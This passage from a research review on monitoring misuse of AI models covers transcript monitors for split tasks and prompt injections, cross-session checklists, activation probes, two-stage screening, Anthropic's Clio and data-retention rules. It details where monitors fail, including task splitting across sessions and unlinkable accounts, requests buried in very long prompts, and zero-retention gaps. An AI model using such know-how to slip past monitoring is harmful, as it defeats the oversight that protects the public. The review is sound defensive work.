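The case is weaker when the user is trying to misuse the agent. Pramod and colleagues copied the harmful split tasks but had the agent refuse at the point where it would first have done harm. The monitor that judged intention flagged 95% of these copies, and the one that judged actions still flagged 47%. The researchers count all these flags as false positives because the agent did no harm. That makes sense if flags are meant to stop the agent, but a provider deciding whether to investigate an account may well want to know that somebody tried to steal a company's data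 and was refused.

### Flags that come too early

On split tasks, the five monitors in the table flagged 78% to 96% of the harmful transcripts, but the first flag fell in the harm window in only 14% to 50% of them. No configuration exceeded 50% with Gemma, and the best with Qwen3.6 reached 54%. These figures are somewhat optimistic because the researchers used the same transcripts to choose each threshold and to measure the result. When they set thresholds on separate transcripts, the best score with Gemma dropped to 38%.

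Nearly all the badly timed flags came too early. The researchers examined 21 of them and found that 18 fell on preparation, such as drafting a deceptive message, looking for someone's login details, or building a profile of a private person. Two more fell on steps that were arguably already harmful, and one had no basis in the conversation. Most of these flags therefore had a real basis in the conversation but fell outside the window as defined.

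The monitor that judged the overall intention also lost credit because it scored users' messages as well as the agent's. It often flagged the request immediately before the agent's first harmful step, and these flags counted as early because the window can open only on an agent's message. When the researchers counted only its scores for the agent's messages, its result rose from 17% to 41%, close to the 43% of the monitor that judged actions. Judging actions is therefore less of an advantage for timing than it appears from the table.

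A monitor that gets a low timing score for flagging a harmful task too early may still prevent the harm. But a reviewer who receives a flag at the drafting stage has little evidence to judge it by and may dismiss it, and an agent that stops whenever it prepares something sensitive would frustrate people with legitimate work.

The location of the window is uncertain. Claude Opus 5 decided where harm began in the split tasks, and a second model chose exactly the same message in only 27 of 40 transcripts. Claude also found no concretely harmful action in 105 of the 1,164 transcripts that were supposed to be harmful.

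The other scores need caution for a different reason. Gemma wrote all the agents' messages in the split tasks and made up their tools' results, so the agents never sent real emails or used real websites. Gemma was also given the harmful goal, which might have left clues for the monitors. The researchers rewrote 50 transcripts without telling Gemma the goal, and one monitor flagged 40 of them instead of 42, so giving it the goal probably made little difference. Real users may still divide their tasks less neatly than the people and models that built these datasets, and they may change course when an agent does something unexpected.

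The permitted false-positive rate of 10% is also far too high for a large service. Pramod and colleagues tried a 2% limit with their three basic monitors on both threats, and no threshold could meet it in five of the six cases. Many harmless transcripts had received the highest scores on the scale, so no threshold could separate them from the harmful ones.

### Separating what a monitor reads from what it judges

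Brown and colleagues want monitors to take in more context, while Pramod and colleagues want them to concentrate on the agent's response. These recommendations are compatible, because a monitor can read the wider context and use it to judge the response.

The first two monitors in the table both judge the agent's action, but one reads only the current message and the other reads the whole conversation. The extra context raised recall from 78% to 94% on split tasks and from 82% to nearly 100% on injections. An agent that transfers money to a stranger may be doing what its user asked, and a monitor can check this only by reading the user's request.

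In *Magnet*, Isak and Dressman (2026) judge only what a model produced, but they add it up across all of one user's sessions. They argue that intentions are a poor thing to track because anyone can describe a request as homework or research, and the stated reason doesn't change what the model produced, such as a working login page.

Magnet uses a checklist in which experts list the components of each kind of attack. A phishing attack, for example, might need a form that captures passwords, an email template and a way to host the page. After each session, a language model reads the assistant's outputs and marks which components they contain. The system adds any new ones to the user's list and flags the user once the list includes a chosen fraction of any one attack's components. Components stay on the list permanently, so later harmless sessions cannot reduce the total.

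Isak and Dressman compared this with two other detectors on 336 scenarios, which combined real ChatGPT conversations with simulated attempts at phishing and at making an incendiary weapon.

| Detector | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Judges each session separately | 44.6% | 96.2% |
| Judges the 20 most suspicious messages from all sessions | 72.0% | 94.5% |
| Magnet | 75.0% | about 95% |

Adding up outputs across sessions found many cases that session-by-session review missed, with almost no loss of precision. The difference between Magnet and the buffer of 20 messages is much less certain, since it comes to roughly five cases if about half the scenarios were harmful.

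Tests of single conversations may also understate the need for monitoring across sessions, because models' own refusals become less reliable when a task is split across sessions. Averaged over nine models, the simulated attempts succeeded 18.7% of the time when one prompt contained the whole task, 26% when the steps came in one conversation, and 37.4% when each step had its own session. Some models did not follow this pattern.

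With a permanent checklist, a busy customer can match every component of an attack through ordinary work. Over a year, a web developer might build login forms, write password-reset emails and set up hosting for several clients, which together cover the whole phishing example. The conversations used as harmless cases don't show how often this would happen to people with long professional histories. The system also cannot detect an attack that the experts never listed, much as a guard model misses a harm that its policy leaves out.

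Magnet reads only outputs, but it uses account data to link sessions from the same user, so it is not an output-only monitor in the sense used here. Without that data, only the first row of the table would apply.

### When the requests come from several accounts

Almost all of these tests assume that one account makes all the requests. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that a determined attacker could switch accounts, although each new one takes time and may require another payment method, and the switching may look unusual. Isak and Dressman suggest linking sessions by payment details, device or IP address, but did not test this.

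Two recent proposals try to work without account information. *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks* (2026) describes a defence that searches a large pool of earlier requests for related ones before it judges a new request. *TwinGate* (2026) describes a monitor for traffic that a provider cannot trace to any user, and reports much better results than earlier monitors, whether or not those monitors had memory.

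*Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports a stricter test of ten policies, including a version of TwinGate and a baseline with no defence. Every policy either failed to stop split tasks or blocked too much harmless use. A policy could block at most 1% of harmless requests for the same functions that the attacker needed, and at most 0.5% of unrelated requests.

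Part of the difficulty is that similar requests may come from unrelated people. Suppose three accounts each ask for one component of a harmful program. The provider sees the same traffic whether one person controls all three accounts or three strangers each need one component. Sun and colleagues prove that the provider cannot distinguish these cases using anything it calculates from the requests, including the model's activations.

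This result is compatible with Khilar's finding that evidence of a distillation campaign builds up from week to week, because distillation requires so many queries that even a slight difference from ordinary use eventually shows. The tasks in the test by Sun and colleagues needed only two to six pieces of code each, so evidence had very little time to accumulate. They conclude that a provider needs information or controls from outside the text, such as reliable links between identities, a cost for creating new ones, or some control over how people use the answers.

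## Controlled tests of monitors that read a model's internal activations

A provider can avoid much of the computation needed to re-read long conversations by reusing work the model has already done. As a language model processes a conversation, it turns each token into a long list of numbers, called activations, and revises that list in a series of layers. Beam, a model from Reflection AI, has 5,120 activations per token at every layer. A token's activations depend on the earlier tokens as well as the token itself, so the word "target" has different activations in a conversation about archery than in one about breaking into a network.

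### How a probe turns activations into a score

A linear probe multiplies each of a token's activations by a weight, adds up the results, and converts the total into a number between 0 and 1:

score = σ(w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w_d h_d + b), where σ(s) = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ˢ)

The h's are the activations, the w's are the weights, d is the number of activations, and b is a constant. Suppose a token had only two activations, 2.0 and −1.0, with weights 1.5 and 0.5, and b were −1. The total would be 3.0 − 0.5 − 1 = 1.5, which gives a score of about 0.82.

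To find the monitor's weights, developers run conversations labelled harmful or harmless through the model and record the activations. They then adjust those weights, without changing the model itself, until the harmful conversations score high and the harmless ones score low.

A linear probe keeps no memory of its own from one token to the next. A recurrent probe has a small memory that it updates after every token. Alfano and colleagues use a kind called a minGRU, with a memory of 128 numbers. Each number changes by this rule:

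new value = (1 − z) × old value + z × candidate

The probe calculates both the candidate and z, a "gate" between 0 and 1, from the current token's activations. The closer z is to 1, the more the candidate replaces the old value. For example, one number in the memory might rise to 0.9 when a user mentions that a server belongs to someone else, although the numbers in a trained probe rarely have such a clear meaning. If the next 100 tokens are routine, each with a gate of 0.001 and a candidate of 0, the number only falls to about 0.81, so it can still affect the score when the user asks the agent to log in. The memory stays the same size however long the conversation gets, so each new token takes the same small amount of computation.

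### A recurrent probe for cyber misuse

In a November 2026 study, Alfano and colleagues tested a recurrent probe on Beam. They trained it on 52,387 conversations, mostly with agents, from deployment data, outside vendors, and an automated system they built to simulate misuse. A language model divided the conversations into pieces, each containing one request, action or explanation, and labelled more than a million of them as harmful or harmless. The researchers then tested the probe on 6,282 other conversations.

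For comparison, the researchers had three general models score each piece, given the conversation up to that point. The table compares the probe with one of them, Moonshot's Kimi K3. The researchers set each monitor's threshold on separate validation conversations so that it flagged at most 5% or 1% of the harmless ones.

| Result on the test conversations | Probe | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful pieces detected, 5% setting | 93.1% | 72.7% |
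| Harmless pieces flagged, 5% setting | 10.8% | 7.2% |
| Harmful conversations detected, 5% setting | 94.1% | 92.6% |
| Harmless conversations flagged, 5% setting | 5.4% | 5.9% |
| Harmful conversations detected, 1% setting | 80.2% | 64.9% |
| Harmless conversations flagged, 1% setting | 1.0% | 1.2% |

The probe leads by 20 points at locating harm within a conversation, which matters to a provider that wants to interrupt an agent at the right moment. Its lead at identifying which conversations to review is only 1.5 points at the 5% setting, because a monitor that misses several harmful pieces can still flag the conversation if it catches another. But the probe has a clear advantage at the 1% setting, which is closer to what a large service would need.

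Even the probe raised its first flag after the first harmful piece in 28% of the harmful conversations, and it raised no flag at all in another 6%.

With 64 people using Beam at once, adding the probe reduced the model's output per second by only 0.6%, but the probe ran on a fifth GPU in addition to Beam's four, so output per GPU fell by about 20%. When the probe shared one of the four GPUs instead, output fell by 4.8%, and the median wait for the first token rose from 288 to 385 milliseconds. Little of the slowdown comes from the probe's arithmetic, which takes about 690,000 operations per token, while Beam needs roughly 46 billion by the usual estimate of two for each parameter in use. But the system holds back every token until the probe's score arrives.

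### Whether the comparison is even

Training gave the probe a large advantage over the text monitors. It was trained on a million pieces labelled by the same process that supplied the correct answers for the test, so it could learn that process's labelling patterns. The text monitors, which had no training for the task, received the policy in a prompt and judged each piece in a single call, with little reasoning.

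The test conversations were new, but they came from the same sources as the training data. Alfano and colleagues measured how much the shared sources matter by training a probe only on their simulated misuse. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the probe scored 0.94 on new simulated conversations and 0.70 on conversations from deployment and vendors. Training on a mixture of all the sources raised the latter score to 0.84.

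The full probe also no longer outperformed the text monitors on CyberSecEval, a separate collection of single requests. At the 5% setting, it caught 78.7% of the harmful requests and flagged 5.7% of the harmless ones, while Kimi K3 caught 75.5% and flagged 2.9%. At false-positive rates below 10%, all three text monitors separated harmful from harmless requests slightly better than the probe did.

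Anthropic ran a fairer comparison while developing the classifiers described earlier. Cunningham and colleagues trained a linear probe and two text classifiers on data from the same distribution, and set each to refuse 0.1% of a collection of ordinary chats. They then tested all three on about 7,000 exchanges from people whose attempts did not appear in the training data. The probe, which used every layer of Claude Sonnet 4, did better than the smaller classifier and almost as well as the larger one, a version of Claude Haiku 4.5, but it flagged more harmless scientific requests.

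*Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, an earlier Anthropic study by Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, found that linear probes performed comparably to a text classifier 2% of the size of the main model. Probes therefore seem to match small text classifiers with similar training while using far less compute. Alfano's 20-point gap is not good evidence that activations reveal more than a trained monitor can find in text.

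### Why long inputs are difficult

Google DeepMind's *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* tests probes on requests for help with cyberattacks, including requests buried in very long prompts. Some of these prompts contain whole code repositories and run to about 900,000 tokens. Training on them takes a lot of resources because their activations must be stored and loaded, so the researchers mostly trained on short prompts and checked whether the probes also worked on long ones.

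The simplest probe averages its raw token scores over the whole prompt. If a harmful request has 200 tokens that score 10 each, and the surrounding code has 900,000 tokens that score −1 each, the average is −0.998, barely above the code's own average of −1.

Taking the highest token score instead solves that problem but makes false flags more likely as prompts get longer. If each harmless token independently has a one-in-a-million chance of scoring high enough to trigger a flag, the monitor will falsely flag about 0.1% of harmless 1,000-token prompts and 59% of harmless 900,000-token prompts.

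One compromise is to average over short windows and take the highest average. The probe the researchers chose for further tests uses ten-token windows and weights some tokens more than others. They also searched for new designs with AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites and tests programs. The table compares some of the results with those of two Gemini models instructed to classify the prompts.

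| Monitor | Harmful long prompts missed | Harmless long prompts flagged | Harmful multi-turn conversations missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average of all tokens | 99.1% | 0.5% | 63.3% |
| Attention probe, weighted average of all tokens | 87.9% | 0.0% | 35.9% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 1.3% | 1.2% | 29.3% |
| MultiMax probe, highest token scores | 0.4% | 7.8% | 30.5% |
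| Highest average over ten-token windows | 3.0% | 1.2% | 26.3% |
| Design found by AlphaEvolve | 4.8% | 1.7% | 32.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.1% | 0.7% | 13.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.4% | 0.2% | 20.9% |

Changing how the probe combines its scores solved most of the problem without training on long prompts. Training on long prompts also worked, but cost 22 times as much.

None of this helped as much with conversations that become harmful over several turns. Although its training data included such conversations, the ten-token probe missed about a quarter of them, nearly twice as many as Gemini 2.5 Flash. This is a serious weakness for misuse monitoring because task splitting works in a similar way.

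The study's overall ranking partly hides these misses because it combines all errors into one figure that counts a false flag on ordinary use ten times as heavily as a missed attack. By that measure, the averaging probe has an error of 6.2%, even though it misses nearly every harmful long prompt. The weighting is defensible for a service where almost all use is harmless, but a provider needs the separate error rates to see which kinds of misuse its monitor misses.

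### Probes on unfamiliar data

Real use can also differ from training data in ways other than length. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained probes on one harmless and one harmful dataset at a time. The probes were at least 98% accurate on new examples from those datasets, but they detected between 0% and 43% of the harmful requests in two other collections.

To find out why, the researchers had GPT-4o rewrite harmful requests as harmless ones with the same structure, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. The probes correctly classified only 8% to 37% of the rewritten requests as harmless and flagged the rest. When GPT-4o also changed the phrasing, accuracy recovered to 83% to 100%. The probes had learned the typical wording of harmful requests in these datasets. They also flagged 40% to 80% of harmless questions that contained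 alarming words, such as how to kill a Python process (stop a running program).

A probe trained on just two datasets can succeed by learning to tell them apart, so these results are close to a worst case. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) repeatedly trained a probe on 17 of 18 datasets and tested it on the one left out. For a Llama model with eight billion parameters, AUC was 0.996 when training and test examples came from the same datasets and 0.912 on the datasets left out. That means the share of pairs in which a harmless prompt outscored a harmful one rose from 0.4% to 8.8%. Across four models, AUC fell by 0.08 to 0.165.

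Broader training data helps a great deal but does not remove the problem. Eleven of Fomin's datasets each contained only harmful or only harmless prompts, so a probe could classify those prompts correctly just by recognising their source. Standard techniques for discouraging such shortcuts did not eliminate the gap.

David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, report a partial remedy. After the user's message, they add a short instruction telling the model to classify it, run the probe there, and then discard the instruction so it cannot affect the reply. This raised AUC on unfamiliar datasets by up to about four points for two models, and by less for a third. The labels "A" and "B" worked about as well as "malicious" and "benign" for ranking prompts, so most of the benefit seems to come from making the model classify at all.

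Better training data can reduce these failures, just as it can reduce the gaps between languages in text classifiers, so neither is a blind spot. But a provider cannot collect training examples of a kind of misuse it has not yet discovered.

### The cost and limits of two-stage screening

Probes take little compute, and larger text classifiers handle unfamiliar material better, so providers combine them. The probe screens everything, and the text classifier checks only what the probe passes on.

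Cunningham and colleagues give typical costs. A linear probe on every layer of Google's Gemma 3 27B model takes about 377,000 operations per token, while a separate classifier with four billion parameters takes about 8 billion. If the probe passes on 5% of the text, and the classifier reads each token once, then:

cost per token = 377,000 + 0.05 × 8 billion ≈ 400 million operations

Using the probe to select which text goes to the classifier takes one-twentieth of the compute needed to run the classifier on everything, and about 0.7% of the compute needed to run the main model. The probe accounts for less than a thousandth of the total, so making it more efficient would save almost nothing. Halving the share of text it passes on would cut the total by about half.

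Combining a probe with a text monitor can also improve accuracy. In the Gemini study, sending the 8% of prompts on which the probe's scores were least certain to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error than either monitor alone, though the margins of uncertainty were wide. A likely explanation from Cunningham and colleagues is that each monitor can correct some of the other's mistakes, because the scores of their probe and text classifier were less closely correlated than those of their two text classifiers.

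But the second stage can correct only what it receives. Suppose 100 of 10 million conversations are harmful, and the probe passes on 5% of all conversations, including 90 of the harmful ones. A classifier with 90% recall then catches 81. It misjudges nine and never reads the other ten. In general:

recall of the system = share of harmful cases passed on × classifier's recall on those cases

Even a perfect classifier would catch only 90 of the 100. But a classifier with a false-positive rate of 0.1% would produce about 500 false flags, compared with 10,000 if it read everything. The real reduction would probably be smaller, because the harmless conversations that the probe passes on are the ones that look most suspicious.

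A provider can lower the probe's threshold so that it passes more conversations to the larger classifier. This helps catch misuse that the probe scores as mildly suspicious, but not unfamiliar misuse that it scores as ordinary. If the probe passes on only a tenth of these unfamiliar cases, the system can catch at most a tenth of them, even if the classifier handles new situations well enough to recognise every one.

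The Gemini design has the same limit, since it treats every prompt below the lower of its two thresholds as harmless. In Anthropic's production system, the probe's score still makes up 55% of the final result after the probe has passed an exchange on.

### What probes leave unseen

As the data-processing argument implies, activations add no information about a user's purpose that is absent from the text. High recall in a test is consistent with this. In the study by Alfano and colleagues, a language model read the conversations to decide which pieces were harmful, so any misuse that left no sign in the text would have counted as harmless. The probe's 93.1% recall therefore covers only harm that a careful reader could find.

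Their probe also resets its memory to zero at the start of each conversation, so it carries nothing over when a user opens a new chat or switches accounts. A provider could store the scores and add them up for each account, but it would still need to link a user's accounts to combine scores across them.

A probe also works only where somebody can read the activations. A business that uses a model through an API receives text, so it cannot run a probe itself. The developer also loses access to the activations when people download a model and run it on their own computers. For example, Moonshot released Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026 and planned to publish its weights by July 27, according to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint evaluation by British and American government institutes. A company that hosts such a model for others can install its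 own probes, but someone running it privately has no reason to.

An outsider who has only the text can run it through a different model and probe that model's activations. Alfano and colleagues used Beam's activations this way to score conversations that another model, DeepSeek V4.1, had generated, and the probe worked about as well on those as on Beam's own. But the outsider then has to run a second large model over the whole conversation, which is the extra computation that probes are meant to avoid.

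## What providers found by analysing use in aggregate

Developers train classifiers and probes to recognise kinds of misuse they already know about. To find other kinds, a provider can group conversations by what people use the model for and look for groups that seem suspicious. Anthropic built a tool called Clio to do this. It described Clio in December 2024 and renamed it Anthropic Insights in August 2026, according to an update to Anthropic's *Clio* (2024).

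### How Clio sorts conversations

Clio usually starts with a random sample of conversations, whether or not a classifier has flagged them. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe five steps:

1. Clio extracts features, which the paper calls facets, from each conversation. Ordinary software counts the turns, while a language model writes a short summary of what the user wanted.
2. It converts each summary into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. An algorithm called k-means then divides the conversations into clusters. It assigns each one to the nearest of many centre points, moves each centre to the average position of its conversations, and repeats.
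3. A model reads a sample of summaries from each cluster and writes a title and description.
4. Clio groups similar clusters under broader headings, and those under broader ones still.
5. Analysts explore the results on a map or in a tree, where they can colour clusters by size, growth or how worrying the conversations are.

In one example, a user asks for a caption for a video about small businesses and marketing. Clio puts the request in a cluster about social media captions, which falls under social media content and, more broadly, digital marketing. Processing 100,000 conversations with Clio cost an estimated $48.81 at 2024 prices, or about a twentieth of a cent each.

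For general research, Clio limits what analysts see. The model leaves private details out of its summaries and cluster descriptions. Clio discards clusters with too few accounts or conversations, and a final check removes any cluster whose description still contains private information. In a test on 5,000 conversations, about 10% of the original texts contained information that could identify a person or small group, compared with about 1.5% of the summaries and none of the cluster descriptions. A language model made these judgments, and it was right 98% of the time on a separate test set.

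To test how well Clio sorts conversations, the researchers had Claude write 19,476 conversations on 20 topics in 15 languages. Clio assigned 94% of them to the right topic, compared with 5% for random guessing. On a second set about subjects such as making illegal drugs, accuracy fell to 84%. Tamkin and colleagues attribute the drop partly to Claude's tendency to avoid such material and partly to overlap between the topics. Clio was less accurate on the material that matters most for misuse monitoring. Real conversations may also be harder to sort than ones Claude wrote to fit a topic. People checked summaries of 200 real conversations and judged 96% of them accurate.

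### Three uses in safety work

Anthropic's best-known discovery with Clio is a spam network it found in September 2024. Many accounts were asking Claude for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, since any publisher might want keywords for a website. But Clio grouped the requests into one large cluster, and staff who investigated the accounts concluded that they were working together and banned them.

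Anthropic already had keyword lists and classifiers for spam, according to Platformer's *How Claude uses AI to identify new threats*. The spam network stood out on Clio's map as an "island" of accounts that did almost nothing else. Clio found these accounts through the meaning of their requests, whereas Facebook's systems had found coordinated accounts through shared targets, addresses and timing. Clio also led Anthropic to a group of accounts producing sexual role-play using identically structured prompts, and to accounts reselling access to Claude. Tamkin and colleagues do not report how many suspicious clusters turned out to be harmless, so Clio's precision is unknown.

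The second use is to watch for unforeseen misuse. Anthropic ran Clio after it released a version of Claude that could operate a computer, and again before the 2024 US elections. The election runs led to bans, mostly for campaign work that the rules already prohibited, such as writing campaign material. The published account of these runs doesn't name any kind of misuse that was new to Anthropic, so the runs are better evidence that Clio can find known kinds of violation than unknown ones.

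Anthropic also used Clio to check its classifiers. A Claude model gave each of 500,000 randomly chosen conversations a concern score from 1 to 5. The researchers then compared each cluster's average score with the share of its conversations that the classifiers had flagged. The correlation was 0.71, so one measure accounts for about half of the variation in the other.

Where the two disagreed, the researchers looked for errors. The classifiers often failed to flag translations of sexually explicit material. Models often produced harmful text on this task in tests by Chu and colleagues. The classifiers also flagged only 31% of conversations in a cluster of role-play on sensitive themes. A missed flag doesn't necessarily mean the user got harmful help, because Claude may have refused. The classifiers also wrongly flagged job seekers' CVs, security-related programming questions, and the combat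 statistics of Dungeons & Dragons characters.

This comparison assumes the concern score is correct. The model's ranking of 200 conversations agreed well with people's (a correlation of 0.84), but the comparison can't reveal misuse that both the score and the classifiers miss.

Averages can also hide rare cases. Suppose one conversation in 100,000 seeks help with a weapon, so a sample of 500,000 contains about five. Even if all five land in the same cluster of 100 conversations and score 5, while the other 95 score 1, the cluster's average is only 1.2. The paper's chart leaves out clusters below 1.75, so this one would not appear. Tamkin and colleagues accept that Clio is not useful for finding a single example of extreme misuse, and that it cannot prove a behaviour is absent.

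### Summarising one user's activity

Anthropic uses a second method, hierarchical summarisation, to examine individual users in depth. It was designed for cases like the click farm, where each interaction looks normal. Sumers and colleagues describe two stages. First, a model condenses each prompt and response, including any images, into a few hundred tokens that record the user's apparent intent and any real-world effects. Then a model reads hundreds of these summaries, usually from one user, and writes a report on the overall pattern.

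Suppose a user has 300 interactions of 10,000 tokens each. Summarizing each interaction in 300 tokens cuts the record from 3 million tokens to 90,000, which a model can read at once. A series of clicks on advertisements is much easier to notice in the summaries.

The report divides the user's activity into types, assigns a level of harm and cites representative interactions. A reviewer who thinks the report indicates a violation reads the cited interactions, plus a random sample of others in case the model cited only those that fit its conclusion.

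The instructions list known harms but also tell the model to flag anything else that is clearly harmful. This let the system flag attempts to buy ingredients and components for explosives, which the list didn't specifically cover. This is a more convincing example of finding unforeseen misuse than those published for Clio. Apart from known testers' activity, the most harmful behaviour Anthropic had found by February 2025 was limited advertising spam on online marketplaces.

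Reviewers judged 96% of single-interaction summaries accurate enough to assess harm, and 98% complete enough. Sumers and colleagues call the reports on users highly reliable but give no recall or false-positive rate for them. A reviewer who starts from worrying reports learns little about users whose reports missed a problem.

Clio and reports on individual accounts can miss different kinds of misuse. If fifty accounts each click on a few advertisements, each report may look harmless, while Clio might group the accounts together. A single persistent user may go unnoticed in Clio's larger clusters but stand out in a report on that user alone.

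### What 832 banned accounts had in common

Providers can also study accounts they have banned. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They chose accounts with enough detail to compare against MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of attackers' techniques, and recorded 13,873 instances of these techniques.

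Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) reports that 560 of the accounts studied (67.3%) used AI to prepare attacks, for instance by writing malware. Only 54 (6.5%) used it for lateral movement, which means moving between systems inside a network after gaining access to it.

Guru and colleagues gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100 by adding up ratings of the attacker, the model's contribution, and the actual or potential impact. They added the ratings rather than multiplying so that an attacker with working malware but no known victim would still receive a substantial score. The score therefore measures how worrying a case is, not how likely an attack is to succeed. The share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second.

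Security teams have traditionally judged attackers by their skill, the range of their techniques and the tools they use. These signals were poor guides to risk among the 832 accounts:

| Signal | What the analysis found |
|---|---|
| Technical skill | It had a correlation of only 0.28 with the rest of the risk score. |
| Number of techniques | It had a correlation of 0.27 with risk. The least skilled attackers used about 16 on average, and the most skilled about 20. |
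| Way of using Claude | About 80% misused Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Risk was about the same for users of the chat interface, the API and the coding tools. |

The stage of the attack was more informative. Accounts that used Claude for lateral movement had an average risk score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all accounts. Part of this difference may be built into the score, which takes into account the harm an attacker asked for. Anthropic expects even this signal to weaken as more attackers use AI inside networks. It thinks a more lasting sign will be the software attackers build around a model so that the model can carry out successive stages with little human input.

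Anthropic had already banned all 832 accounts, so these correlations show how well the signals rank known attackers, but not how well they separate attackers from ordinary customers. An unusually wide range of attack techniques could still be a good reason to investigate an account.

The rise in risk is also hard to interpret, because the data cover only accounts that Anthropic detected and banned. Suppose 500 lower-risk and 500 higher-risk attackers use a service in each half of the year. If the provider catches 200 lower-risk and 100 higher-risk attackers in the first half, 33% of the banned accounts are higher risk. If it catches 200 lower-risk and 255 higher-risk attackers in the second half, the share rises to 56%, although the attackers haven't changed.

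Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the increase. They also point to a shift in techniques, with the use of AI to find accounts inside a compromised network rising by 8.9% and its use for phishing falling by 8.6%. But these figures come from the same banned accounts, so they could also reflect a change in detection. Early bans may also make later stages of an attack look rarer, since an attacker banned for writing malware can't use the same account inside a network.

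Total ban figures are even less useful for measuring how much misuse occurs. Anthropic (2025) reported 690,000 banned accounts for the first half of 2025, and Anthropic (2026) reported 1.45 million for the second. The company doesn't explain how much of the increase came from more misuse, more users or better detection. The later total can include bans for breaking its terms of service or its rules on supported regions. Of 52,000 appeals in the second half, Anthropic upheld 1,700, or about 3%.

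Figures from different companies are also hard to compare. Anthropic reported 5,005 pieces of content to the US child protection center in the second half of 2025, far below OpenAI's total for the first half of 2026. But the companies have different products and numbers of users, and Anthropic counted pieces of content while OpenAI counted reports.

### Use that providers cannot analyse together

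Clio's safety runs covered consumer conversations and part of the traffic on Anthropic's own API. They left out certain accounts, including those of trusted organisations with zero data retention, which means Anthropic doesn't keep their prompts and responses.

Anthropic still offers this arrangement for most of its models, subject to approval, according to *API and data retention*. It keeps the results of its safety classifiers for these customers, and may keep content where the law requires it or to combat misuse. As with Google's logs, an exchange that the classifiers didn't flag leaves no text to cluster or summarise later.

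On June 9, 2026, Anthropic began requiring 30-day data retention for its most capable models, including Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, it did so because some misuse is detectable only across many requests. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reports that the company expected the rule to be unpopular and said in a risk report that it could damage the business, especially if competitors didn't do the same.

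OpenAI acknowledges in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) that its existing safety systems for zero-retention customers judge each interaction separately. In August it previewed Private Safety Processing, which looks for patterns across interactions without letting OpenAI's staff read them. Aleah Houze, the company's head of product policy, gave Axios the example of someone who asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation and about remote access in another.

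Anthropic then relaxed its rule. In September it announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which uses automated systems to check recent activity that customers can store in their own cloud accounts. Until the system was ready, eligible customers could use Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with zero data retention, according to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*. For eligible customers of Amazon's cloud service, AWS, the exemption covers internal use until December 31, 2026, according to HKU SPACE's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 on AWS*.

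The two systems differ in who receives a flag. OpenAI gets the category and severity but no text, so it can act on a warning but can't check it. Anthropic sends the flag to the customer, whose staff investigate. That should work well against a dishonest employee or a thief using stolen credentials, but not if the customer is misusing the model. Most eligible customers are probably large, established companies, which makes misuse by the customer less likely. Neither announcement explains whether the systems can compare one customer's traffic with another's.

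Other traffic reaches a model through a cloud company. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* extends the 30-day rule to these services, but on Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud's Agent Platform the retained data stays with the cloud provider. For Fable 5.1 on Bedrock, AWS keeps prompts and responses for its own safety reviews and doesn't have to share them with Anthropic. An operation that uses both Bedrock and Anthropic's API may therefore look small to each company. Anthropic does, however, process the data itself on Microsoft Foundry and on one of the two versions offered through Google Cloud.

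Resale leaves a gap in monitoring even when Anthropic can read the traffic. When a seller gives many people access through one account, a report on that account mixes their activity, and a ban removes the seller without identifying the buyers.

De Mello Barreto (2025) points out in *Balancing Safety and Privacy* that people can also switch providers after a ban or use several at once. Each provider then has only part of the evidence. He suggests a central system through which developers could warn one another, but notes that requiring companies to report only what they find might discourage them from looking.

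When people run a model on their own hardware, its developer has no conversations to analyse. Anyone who can download a capable enough model can avoid account bans, retention rules and tools like Clio. Aggregate analysis therefore gives a provider a better picture of its own service, but not of AI misuse as a whole.

### The privacy objection and the cost of answering it

Wider analysis means that software examines the conversations of many people who have done nothing wrong. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the US Supreme Court extended constitutional protection to records of a phone's location, partly because they can reveal personal associations. De Mello Barreto argues that conversations with an AI model can reveal intimate thoughts directly. His legal argument is about monitoring that a government requires, but these conversations are also sensitive when a company chooses to analyse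 them. Platformer adds that another company could use a tool like Clio for advertising, persuasion or surveillance.

One reply to the privacy concern is that analysts see only aggregated results. On that basis, Anthropic let three outside research groups each study about 250,000 conversations through its Insights tool. But discarding small clusters also discards rare misuse, and investigators can't ban anyone if clusters aren't linked to accounts. For safety work, Anthropic therefore turns off both the minimum cluster size and the final privacy check, and it can trace results back to accounts. The privacy test's finding that no cluster description contained private information doesn't apply to these runs.

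Limits on access are then users' main protection. Only a few authorised staff can see the results of Clio's safety runs, and Anthropic doesn't ban accounts automatically based on clusters alone. Hierarchical summaries have the same access restrictions as the original conversations. For data retained under the 30-day rule, Anthropic says that staff can read conversations only through a controlled process, for example after an automated flag, and that a tamper-proof log records each access.

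These limits probably reduce detection less than aggregation does, because software can still examine everything. But they slow investigations and make the company rely more on its automated systems, since random audits of unflagged conversations would expose more innocent users to human review.

Short retention limits how much a leak or an abuse of access could expose, but it makes slow misuse harder to detect. A 30-day record should be enough to detect a spam campaign that sends thousands of requests in a week. If someone asks for one part of a harmful task every six weeks, the record never contains two parts at once unless an earlier request was flagged and kept. A provider could keep short summaries for longer, but those would also be records of what people said.

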